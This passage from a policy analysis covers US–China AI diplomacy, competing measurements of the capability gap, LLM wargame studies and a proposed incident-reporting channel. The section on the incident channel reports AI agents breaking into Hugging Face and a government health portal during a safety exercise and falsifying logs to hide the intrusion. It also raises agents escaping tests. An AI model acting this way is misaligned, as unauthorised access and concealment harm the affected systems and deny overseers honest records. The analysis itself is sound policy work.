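The number of games can make the evidence look stronger than it is. Chupilkin's 320 games used only four models. Across the four versions of the game, 96% of GPT-5's games ended in war, compared with 33% of Sonnet's, and Sonnet started no wars in the basic two-agent version. A researcher who had tested only one model could have concluded that war was almost inevitable or that it was rare. Running the same model another thousand times would measure its behaviour more precisely but would provide no more evidence about governments.

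The models have also learned from human writing, including a great deal about game theory and nuclear strategy. When an agent reasons backwards from the last turn, it may be reproducing a textbook argument, so results that agree with a theory may not independently support it. Chupilkin does not claim that the results apply directly to states and recommends using such experiments to explore theories and suggest hypotheses.

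Direct comparisons have produced conflicting results about whether AI models or people are more aggressive. *AI Arms and Influence* cites a study by Lamparth and colleagues in which models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a US–China crisis. The National Security Institute's *Artificial Instinct* (2024) describes an exercise about Taiwan with the opposite result. The human team repeatedly raised the stakes and signalled that it was willing to confront China, while the AI team played defensively and tried to limit the conflict. Researchers therefore can't assume that models exaggerate human aggression and adjust for it.

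War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* argues that wargames should include AI because governments will use it in their decisions, but that researchers need to calibrate the AI players first. If a government takes advice from a language model, its rival also has to predict the model's tendencies. The experiments are more useful for studying those tendencies than for predicting what governments would do without AI advice.

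### The missing experiment

None of the studies described here randomly gave some negotiators verified information about a rival's capability while they discussed a pause. The CSIS study came closest because it randomised what players knew, but its players were handling a crisis against a scripted opponent. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* examined human players' choices about safety, not treaty negotiations.

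Such an experiment could ask two teams to negotiate the length of a pause and the inspections to go with it. Some pairs would receive only each other's claims about their AI, while others would receive a report that both teams knew to be accurate. Researchers would also vary the true gap in capability, since the race models predict that disclosure calms rivals who are far apart and alarms those who are close. After the talks, each team would choose in secret whether to keep the agreement. The results would show whether verified information makes teams more likely to reach an agreement and to keep it.

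The experiment would need many more players than the expert games have had. If verified information raised the share of talks ending in agreement from 50% to 70%, researchers would need about 93 negotiations with the information and 93 without it to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect. With two people on each side, that would take 744 participants, and comparing wide gaps with narrow ones would take more.

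## What Washington and Beijing believe about the gap, and how their talks have gone

The talks between the United States and China come closest to testing these ideas on real governments. Since May 2024 the two have agreed on human control over some military decisions, a regular dialogue about AI and a channel for reporting incidents. They have not agreed to slow AI development or to inspect each other's work. Conflicting beliefs about who is ahead could be one reason, although it is hard to establish what either government believes.

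### Why measurements of the gap disagree

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, calculated in January 2026 that the best Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023. The lag ranged from four to fourteen months. Epoch combines many test results into one index, then measures how much earlier an American model reached the best Chinese model's score.

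Stanford University's AI Index, an annual survey, makes the gap look much smaller. It uses ratings from a website where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers. The best American model led the best Chinese one by 9.3% in January 2024, by 1.7% in February 2025 and by 2.7% in March 2026.

These percentages are hard to interpret because the rating scale has no natural zero. A model rated 1,500 leads one rated 1,460 by 2.7% and should win about 56% of the votes between them. If the website added 1,000 points to every rating, the lead would fall to 1.6%, but the expected share of votes would stay the same. People asking everyday questions may also see little difference between two models that differ greatly on hard research problems.

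The size of a gap in months depends on how fast AI is improving. If the best models gain 14 points a year on an index, a model that is 7 points behind is six months behind. If progress doubles in speed, the same 7 points are three months. The time a follower would need to catch a leader that had stopped can also differ from the lag. In Gan's main scenario, a follower six months behind needs twelve months to catch up.

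Both measures cover only models that outsiders can test. If American companies hold their strongest models back for longer than Chinese companies do, the measured gap will be smaller than the real one. A secret Chinese model would have the opposite effect.

People also confuse the gap between the two countries with the gap between open and closed models. Many leading Chinese developers publish their models' weights, the numbers learned in training, so anyone can run the models. The leading American companies mostly keep theirs closed. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, reported in December 2025 that open models trailed closed ones by four to eight months. That figure is often a reasonable stand-in for the gap between the two countries, but it would not reflect a strong closed model from China.

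Distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs, can make a lagging developer look more independent than it is. In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. Anthropic supports tighter controls on chip exports, so it had an interest in publicising the accusation. If the accusation is true, some of the Chinese models' scores depend on continued access to American models, and Chinese progress would slow if that access ended.

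A model's test score can depend as much on the software around it as on the model itself. In September 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a set of game-like puzzles whose rules the player has to work out. Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard software and 99.9% with software that used OpenAI's features for managing long tasks. An evaluator who tested an American model with software that used its maker's features, and an equally good Chinese model with the standard software, could therefore report a 37-point American lead that didn't exist.

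Negotiators would need more precise figures than these. In the calculations based on Gan's model, a pause was feasible when the follower was nine months behind but not when it was six months behind. Epoch's range of four to fourteen months includes both.

### DeepSeek as a shock to belief

DeepSeek's R1, released on 20 January 2025, changed what many Americans believed about the gap. A month earlier, DeepSeek had reported that the final training run of V3, R1's base model, cost about $5.6 million. That figure left out earlier research and experiments, but many readers took it as the whole cost of matching the best American companies. On 27 January, Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value, and President Trump called DeepSeek a "wake-up call" for American industry.

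The gap itself had probably changed much less. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that week that V3 came close to American models seven to ten months older and that its cost fitted the usual fall in prices. He was also arguing for stricter export controls, which would be harder to defend if China had already caught up without the best chips. But his estimate is close to the average lag that Epoch later calculated, which suggests DeepSeek surprised people who had thought China was much further behind.

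A shock like this does not necessarily help bargaining, because in Fearon's model a deal depends on how far apart the two sides' estimates are. Suppose Washington had put America's chance of winning at 90% and Beijing had put it at 70%. If DeepSeek's success lowered the estimates to 80% and 60%, the difference would still be 20 points and a deal would be no easier. The shock would help only if it lowered Washington's estimate more than it lowered Beijing's.

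In the race models, a leader that discovers a close rival cuts safety to stay ahead. American policy after January 2025 looks broadly like this, since the AI plan the White House published in July 2025 was titled *Winning the Race*. But Trump had ordered officials to pursue global dominance in AI on 23 January 2025, four days before the market fell over DeepSeek, so DeepSeek may have strengthened an existing policy.

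### What Americans say about China

American estimates of the gap vary with the speaker's argument. David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, said in June 2025 that China might be only three to six months behind, while arguing that strict limits on exports to friendly countries would push them towards Chinese technology. In November 2025, when Nvidia wanted permission to sell China more chips, its chief executive at the time, Jensen Huang, told the *Financial Times* that China would win the AI race. He later softened this to say that China was "nanoseconds" behind.

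A year later, the administration said the United States had a comfortable lead. *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’* (Frudd, 2026) quotes Trump as saying after his November meeting with Xi Jinping that the United States was leading "by a lot", with China second and no other country close. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the AI talks for Washington, said the United States was ahead and had to stay ahead.

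Bessent also said that China was "probably many years behind" in chips. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, he based this on the small number of Chinese orders for Nvidia's H200, the best AI chip that China could buy under licence. He thought Chinese companies were ordering few because they were trying to build their own.

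The orders are weak evidence of what Beijing believes. China may be confident in its own chips, or it may accept slower progress now to avoid depending on a supplier that Washington controls. Chinese companies may also have had other ways to get computing power. In November 2026, American authorities were investigating alleged smuggling of advanced chips and restricting Chinese companies' use of rented chips abroad.

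China could be many years behind in making chips but only months behind in AI models, because it can import some chips, rent others and learn from published research.

Chris McGuire, a former American official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, is less confident than President Trump. According to VOA, the American government's international broadcaster, he thinks the United States is ahead but China remains close enough to believe it can catch up. McGuire and Trump could agree on the size of the gap and still disagree about whether the American lead is secure.

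### What Chinese officials and developers say

Chinese officials seldom put a number on the gap in public. Xi made the clearest statement in April 2025, when he told the Communist Party's Politburo that China's AI had improved greatly but remained weak in basic theory and key technologies. He called on the country to face the gap squarely and redouble its efforts. A 2017 plan aims to make China a world leader in AI by 2030. The speech and the plan suggest that China's leaders think they are behind and expect to catch up, as McGuire supposes.

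Xi wanted the officials he was addressing to work harder, so he had some reason to stress China's weaknesses. With foreigners, Beijing has an incentive to look weak, because that might persuade Washington that it can relax, but also an incentive to look strong, because that would suggest that export controls have failed.

Chinese developers have been more specific. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, estimated in a 2024 interview that the best Chinese teams needed about four times as much computing power as the best foreign ones. He attributed a factor of two to weaker model design and training methods, and another factor of two to getting less out of their data. He said DeepSeek's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money.

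At a conference in Beijing in January 2026, Justin Lin, then the technical head of Alibaba's Qwen models, estimated that a Chinese company had a less than 20% chance of overtaking OpenAI and Anthropic within three to five years. Tang Jie, a founder of the Chinese developer Zhipu, warned that the gap might be widening. Both men worked for companies that wanted to sell their models, so these remarks are more informative than a boast would be. But a developer that wants more chips or public money also benefits from appearing to be behind.

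Lin's estimate is compatible with McGuire's view. A government may race for a 20% chance if it thinks the prize is large enough, or may believe it can do better than its engineers expect. Party leaders also have intelligence about American companies that a developer at Alibaba would not see, and may hear exaggerated reports from officials who want larger budgets. So neither Xi's public statements nor the developers' doubts show what Beijing would assume in negotiations over a pause.

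### From Geneva to Washington

The two governments held their first official talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024, after Presidents Biden and Xi agreed to them the previous November. The American delegation wanted to discuss the risks of advanced AI and raised concerns about Chinese misuse of it. The Chinese delegation objected to American restrictions on China's technology and wanted the United Nations to be the main forum for governing AI. The talks produced no joint statement, and there was no second round before Biden left office.

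In Lima in November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their statement did not require either side to stop training a model, reveal what its AI could do or admit an inspector. It would probably have appealed to leaders whether their country was ahead or behind in AI, because few would want to let a machine decide whether to use nuclear weapons.

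Trump and Xi agreed on a trade truce when they met in Busan, South Korea, in October 2025, and Xi named AI as one of several areas where the two countries could cooperate. They visited each other's capitals in May and September 2026. China's ambassador to Washington, Xie Feng, later said the visits had produced an agreement to build a relationship of "constructive strategic stability", as ifeng's *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能* (2026) reports. A formal arrangement on AI followed the second visit.

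Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reports that the AI discussions were part of economic and trade consultations held shortly before the September summit. Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng led them, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, from Taiwan's UDN. Bessent focused on setting up a channel for the two governments to notify each other of serious AI incidents.

According to the Chinese record of the meeting, Xi told Trump that the two countries could continue their dialogue and jointly prevent the misuse of AI (Stan 2026, *‘Always under human control’*). The White House announced the dialogue and the incident channel on 25 September, and Beijing confirmed them the next day.

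ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints the American and Chinese announcements, which almost match. In both, the dialogue will cover "risks and benefits". The White House calls the technology "super intelligence", or SI, Trump's preferred name for all AI, while the Chinese text calls it AI. A reader could easily take the American name to mean that the talks concern only AI far more capable than people. Neither text mentions the gap, inspections or limits on development.

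They also left the channel almost undefined. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough or what each side would have to report. Wallstreetcn's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行？* reports that on 8 October a journalist asked China's foreign ministry when the dialogue would first meet and whether senior officials would attend, and the ministry referred the question to the responsible department.

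### Shenzhen and after

In New York on 10 November, Bessent said Washington wanted the dialogue to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to remarks quoted in ChinaTechNews' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command. At the same event, Xie asked for cooperation to be the main theme and for differences to be managed carefully.

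Beijing also asked Washington to ease its technology restrictions. The China Daily editorial *中美在人工智能领域的对话与合作有利于管控风险* (2026) accused the United States of contradicting itself by promoting cooperation on AI while limiting high-technology exports to China. On 16 November, the US Commerce Department tightened the rules again, this time on remote access to advanced chips and servers, and China's foreign and commerce ministries objected.

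The same day, a journalist asked the foreign ministry about an AI declaration the United States had signed with nine other countries. Its spokesperson replied that AI belonged to all humanity and that countries should not draw ideological lines or form closed and exclusive groups, according to Jiemian's *外交部：各方应携手促进人工智能发展和治理* (2026). China had made a similar point in Geneva when it asked for the United Nations to take the lead.

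Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. According to the Chinese account reported in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi asked for more communication and coordination on AI's safety risks and said AI must always remain under human control. At the summit, Trump rejected "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence, though he also spoke of agreeing on "moderate" safety rules with Xi.

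The next day, Bessent announced that the two presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not start a major military operation alone. This goes further than the nuclear statement of 2024, but it is less firmly established. No written statement from the meeting included it, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government had explained how anyone would monitor compliance. They also had not defined a major operation or said how much a human would have to do.

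UDN reported that the next round of the AI dialogue would take place on 27 November. As of 4 December, neither government appeared to have published an account of it. Sky News Arabia's *الصين ترد على تحذير واشنطن لشركاتها قبيل قمة ميامي* (2026) reports that Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December, and that the trade truce ends on 10 January 2027. It also describes an American warning that new Chinese rules could create risks for companies that check their supply chains. If the warning is right, the rules could also hinder chip tracking under a future agreement.

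### Do beliefs about the gap explain so little agreement?

If McGuire is right, China will talk but will not accept limits on its progress while it thinks it can catch up. This fits the record, as China has agreed to exchange views, report incidents and keep humans in charge of weapons, none of which would hold it behind the United States. McGuire thought September's modest results might already be close to the most the relationship would allow.

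Jake Sullivan, Biden's former national security adviser, has said that another obstacle is that Beijing sees proposed limits as a trap. Any follower could see a limit that way if it expected the limit to lock in the leader's advantage. China has some grounds for suspicion, since Washington tightened its chip rules three days before the Shenzhen meeting and says openly that it must stay ahead.

The two accounts imply different remedies. If China refuses limits because it overestimates its chance of catching up, accurate information about American progress might make it more willing to sign. If it refuses because it distrusts American motives, the same information could make it more suspicious by showing how large an advantage the agreement would preserve. Equal limits on both sides, or help with civilian AI in return for restraint, would better address Sullivan's problem.

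The talks have not properly tested either account. Neither government is publicly known to have offered the other a limit on frontier development, so this record doesn't show whether China would refuse one. The United States, which thinks it is ahead, has shown no wish for a limit, and its opposition alone would be enough to explain why there is no pause. Trump said he wanted no regulation that would "destroy trillions of dollars of value", and in September he was reluctant to add guardrails that might weaken American leadership.

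Overconfidence on both sides could still be part of the reason. If both governments overrate their own chances of winning, they can agree only if they strongly fear racing.

But American confidence may have helped start the talks. In the Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, says Trump's belief in a US lead gives him "more leeway" to approve them. A president who thought China was about to overtake the US might fear that any exchange would help it do so. Chan still considers an AI arms control treaty very unlikely for the foreseeable future.

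### Chips, elections and the danger itself

Beijing's conduct in Shenzhen may have had more to do with chips than with the risks of AI. In The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*, the economist Alicia Garcia Herrero argues that China needs to stop a spiral of new export controls and sees Trump as its best hope. On this reading, Beijing cooperates on AI safety partly to stay on good terms with him. China's choice of a trade negotiator to lead the talks fits this reading, as does the American choice of the Treasury secretary, but both governments may have been using an existing working relationship.

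Export controls affect the bargaining whatever China's motive is. By slowing China, they could give the United States more time to react if China broke out of a pause, and a pause depends on having that time. They also give China more reason to see a pause as another way of holding it back, and to build its own chips, which Washington would find harder to count. The United States could offer to relax some controls in return for verified limits, but this would shorten its time to react.

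Trump's party suffered setbacks in the November midterm elections, though Wu Xinbo of Fudan University told the *Global Times* that this had not changed the president's basic approach to China. Treasury and Commerce officials were also disagreeing about chip restrictions. Huang had resigned from Nvidia after revelations of an affair with a suspected Chinese spy, which made concessions on chips harder to defend. A Chinese official would have trouble judging whether the rules of 16 November reflected a settled American strategy, a dispute between departments or a reaction to the scandal.

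The two leaders also describe the danger differently. ChinaTechNews' *China, US to open AI 'comm channel'* (September 2026) contrasts Trump's repeated dismissals of the idea that AI could threaten humanity with Xi's insistence on human control. In Shenzhen, Trump called the technology "almost completely good", with "some bad elements" that needed watching. If both men mean what they say, agreeing on the exact capability gap would not bring them much closer to a pause.

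Xi's words may not show that he fears losing control of AI as some American researchers do. "Human control" can also mean control by the party. China also gives up little by supporting safety while Washington refuses global rules. Trump told reporters that "whoever wins SI wins". If he believes that, he will place a high value on winning even if he also sees the danger.

Each of these explanations can account for a dialogue that has produced few commitments, so the record so far gives no basis for ranking them. China's behaviour when the trade truce ends would be more informative. If China keeps the AI talks going after trade relations break down, its concern about AI is probably more than a way to win relief from controls. If Washington relaxed its controls and China still refused to discuss limits, McGuire's account would look stronger.

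### Companies that want to slow down

In the weeks before the September summit, people in the AI industry called for slower development or stricter rules. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, proposed outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordination across the industry and global cooperation. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, agreed that the frontier needed pacing. In November, Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that he found it hard to imagine people keeping control of a superintelligence a thousand times smarter than they are.

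These calls give Beijing evidence that some of the best-informed Americans think the danger is real. But it may also look as if the companies have changed their position because they want to stop while they are ahead. A Chinese official could reasonably ask why American companies want everyone to show restraint just when their government says the United States has a large lead. The companies would be more convincing if they gave up something that a company seeking only to keep its lead would not give up.

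The companies also can't promise anything on behalf of the United States. When Representative Yassamin Ansari reposted Wang's essay, she called for an urgent pause in advanced AI development, but the president had just ruled out anything that would "control or stifle" it. If American companies slowed down without their government, China would gain time to catch up without having to do anything in return. No public evidence shows that the companies' appeals caused the September agreement, although the appeals may have made a dialogue easier for Trump to justify.

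### The case for expecting more from talks

Several experts think a weak dialogue is a sensible start. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University told VOA that the easiest gain would come from discussing how each country sees the risks and what it can do at home to reduce them. Melanie Sisson of Brookings expected no breakthrough in November but thought even a modest agreement could support later ones. McGuire doubts limits but also thinks dialogue could build confidence and help both governments understand the risks.

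In Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), the legal scholar Gilad Abiri makes a more ambitious proposal, that the two governments next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. Such rules would be easier to accept than a pause, since each government would apply them to its own companies and neither would have to reveal who was ahead. But they would not cover a powerful model that a company used internally and never released.

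Nuclear history gives these hopes some support, because the strongest verification systems all followed weaker ones. But the Geneva talks of 2024 were also meant as a start, and nothing came of them for more than two years. The new dialogue is backed by two presidents who meet often, which may keep it going longer. But the dialogue also depends on those presidents, and Trump will leave office in January 2029, around when Plan A's agreement would begin.

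### What an incident channel can correct

The channel deals mainly with mistaken beliefs about intentions. In July 2026, nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a safety exercise and tried to hide the break-in by falsifying logs. An OpenAI agent also got into an Australian government health data portal. If American agents did the same to a Chinese ministry, Beijing might assume Washington had ordered an attack.

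The risk of blaming the wrong side is already visible. After Shenzhen, Bessent said that any AI-based attack came from Chinese models, although OpenAI's agents had carried out the best-known one of the year. He may have meant only deliberate attacks by criminals or states. But an official who assumes that AI-based attacks come from Chinese models would find it hard to believe that a Chinese intrusion was an accident.

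Suppose an intrusion comes from American computers, and Chinese officials think there is a 30% chance that it is deliberate. They expect Washington to send a prompt warning after 80% of accidents but only 20% of attacks. If a warning arrives, their estimate of the chance of an attack falls to about 10%. If Washington would be just as likely to send one after an attack, to cover its tracks, the warning is not evidence either way and the estimate stays at 30%. To be convincing, the warning therefore has to come with something that an attacker would be reluctant to give, such as the agents' full records or help in shutting them down.

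With the same numbers, if no warning arrives, the chance of an attack rises to 63%. This could make an honest government look guilty. According to OpenAI's technical report, the attack on Hugging Face lasted from 11 to 13 July, and the company did not find until 20 July that its agents were likely responsible. A government can't give warning of an accident that its own companies haven't noticed. If no warning comes in the first week of an incident, having a channel may therefore make that week more dangerous, unless both sides know how slow detection can be.

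Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first need to make its large AI companies report serious incidents to it. The two governments would then have to agree on a threshold for warning each other and probably give the work to technical staff. He thinks a likely trigger is an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to computers in either country. Chan would focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that closed a hospital, while Sisson would quickly send any incident involving nuclear command to the two leaders. A low threshold would produce more warnings and more practice, but would reveal more of each side's weaknesses to the other.

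Reports of incidents could also change beliefs about the danger. If each government told the other about agents that had escaped from tests or hidden what they were doing, the two might come to share a view of the risk that neither would accept from the other's speeches. An incident report is somewhat more believable than a general warning because it embarrasses the country that sends it.

The channel would reveal much less about who is ahead. If China reported that one of its AI agents had broken through a well-defended network, Washington would learn that China had at least one system able to do so, but not whether it had a better one. A country that reported few incidents might have weak AI, good safeguards or poor reporting. Governments worried about revealing their abilities would also have a reason to leave out the most impressive accidents.

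The exchange of testing methods that Bessent described could do more to narrow the disagreement over the gap. If both governments ran the same tests on the same released models with the same software, they could avoid differences like the one between Astra's two scores. They would still have to guess at the capabilities of each other's unreleased models.
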